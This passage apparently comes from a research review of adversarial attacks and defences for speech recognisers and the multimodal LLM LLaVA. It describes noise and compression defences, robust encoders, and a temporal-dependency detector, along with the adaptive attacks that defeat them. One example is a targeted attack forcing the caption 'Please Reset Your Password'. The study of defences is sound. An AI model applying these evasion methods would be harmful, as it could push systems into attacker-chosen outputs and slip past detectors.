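Qin and colleagues did the same with simulated rooms in place of noise. Carlini and Wagner found that making the perturbation survive noise added about 10 dB of distortion, which makes its peak about three times as high. MP3 compression is harder to include because it rounds values, and rounding has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore computed the loss on the compressed sound but calculated the gradient as if compression changed nothing. This added about 15 dB of distortion, which makes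 the peak between five and six times as high.

If these increases apply to the average attack, its perturbation would rise from −31 dB to about −21 dB or −16 dB. The perturbation's peak would then be 9% or 16% of the recording's peak, instead of 3%. Compression alone therefore does little to protect against an attacker who expects it, but it forces the attacker to add more noise.

Noise has a similar effect on images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that adding random noise to each image just before LLaVA processes it raised caption quality under attack from almost nothing to about the level of models with robust encoders. It barely reduced the quality of captions for unaltered images. The noise moved the features of altered images much further than those of unaltered ones, and mostly toward those of the originals. As the noise increased,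 the cosine similarity between the features of an altered image and those of its original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point the same way.

The defence also helped against an attacker who averaged the loss over random noises. It failed against a fully informed attacker who adapted to it, so the study recommends it only where the attacker doesn't know how the defender processes the image. The attacks in this test were untargeted, so they don't show whether noise stops an attacker from making the model output a chosen sentence.

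### Encoders trained to resist attacks

A defender can also change the model itself. Adversarial training shows a model altered inputs during training, together with the correct output:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta;\, I+\delta,\, S)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $S$ for the correct text and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any pixel. The inner step is an untargeted attack, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage from the attack.

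*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares several ways of applying this to LLaVA. The most successful use AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as LLaVA's original, trained on a very large scale on altered images and their texts. The researchers tested targeted attacks on 25 MSCOCO photographs with three target sentences, including "Please Reset Your Password", and ran the search for 10,000 steps. They plot the success rates but don't give exact numbers. The table also shows CIDEr scores on MSCOCO for unaltered images and for the strongest untargeted attack at 8/255.

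| Image encoder | CIDEr, unaltered | Targeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255 | CIDEr, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | succeed almost always at both limits | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | partly resisted at 4/255, largely successful at 8/255 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | suppressed at both limits | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 112.8 | suppressed at both limits | 56.2 |

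AdvXLCLIP-L barely lowers caption quality on MSCOCO, but on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, it lowers the score from 79.4 to 71.9. FARE lowers quality more and gives less protection. According to the study, this is because FARE's features must stay close to CLIP's, which limits how much the encoder can change.

Adversarial training of LLaVA with its original encoder lowered the average score on the two sets of photographs from 100.3 to 54.8 for unaltered images, and the score fell to zero under the strongest attack. Adding a robust encoder next to the original one didn't help much either. Under a simpler attack at 8/255, the MSCOCO score was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone but only 10.9 with AdvXL-G and CLIP together, because the attacker could still exploit CLIP.

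These are the best results so far for a defended captioner, but they are limited evidence about targeted attacks. There were only 75 attempts per model, so even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The target sentences are also unlike any normal caption. It may be easier to make the model produce a sentence that describes a plausible scene, particularly if the scene resembles the photograph.

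The limits on the perturbation were also small. At 8/255, each pixel could change by half as much as in Wang and colleagues' attacks, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Attackers could no longer make the defended models produce a chosen sentence, but untargeted attacks still often made the captions wrong and cut the models' scores by about half.

### Checking part of a recording against the whole

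A defender can also try to detect altered recordings instead of making the recogniser robust. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) rely on the expectation that the first half of an ordinary recording will produce roughly the first half of its transcript. A perturbation optimised for the whole recording may stop working when the second half is missing.

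The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, on its own. It then transcribes the whole recording and compares the first transcript with the corresponding beginning of the full one. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it flags the recording.

Suppose a model transcribes an ordinary clip as "the weather is nice today". It transcribes the first half alone as "the weather is", which matches the start of the full transcript. An attacker then alters the clip so that the full transcript becomes "open all the doors tonight". If the model still transcribes the first half of the altered clip as "the weather is", the detector compares this with "open all the", finds a word error rate of 100%, and raises an alarm.

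Yang and colleagues tested this detector on several attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. Using word error rate for comparison, it ranked an altered recording as more suspicious than an unaltered one more than 90% of the time. The method works with any recogniser and needs no retraining, but it requires a second transcription.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to satisfy it. With $x_{1/2}$ for the first half of a recording and $t_{1/2}$ for the matching part of the target, the new loss is

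$$\text{loss}(x+\delta,\, t) + \text{loss}\left((x+\delta)_{1/2},\, t_{1/2}\right)$$

The perturbation then has to make the model transcribe the whole clip as the target and the first half as the beginning of the target. The defender can respond by cutting the clip at a random point, and the attacker can counter this by averaging over many cuts.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who knew of it and reported that it held up well. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences and defeated this one with an attack designed for it. The detector can still catch recordings from attackers who are unaware of it. No one has yet tested the audiovisual detector, which compares lip movements with sound, against an attack designed for it.
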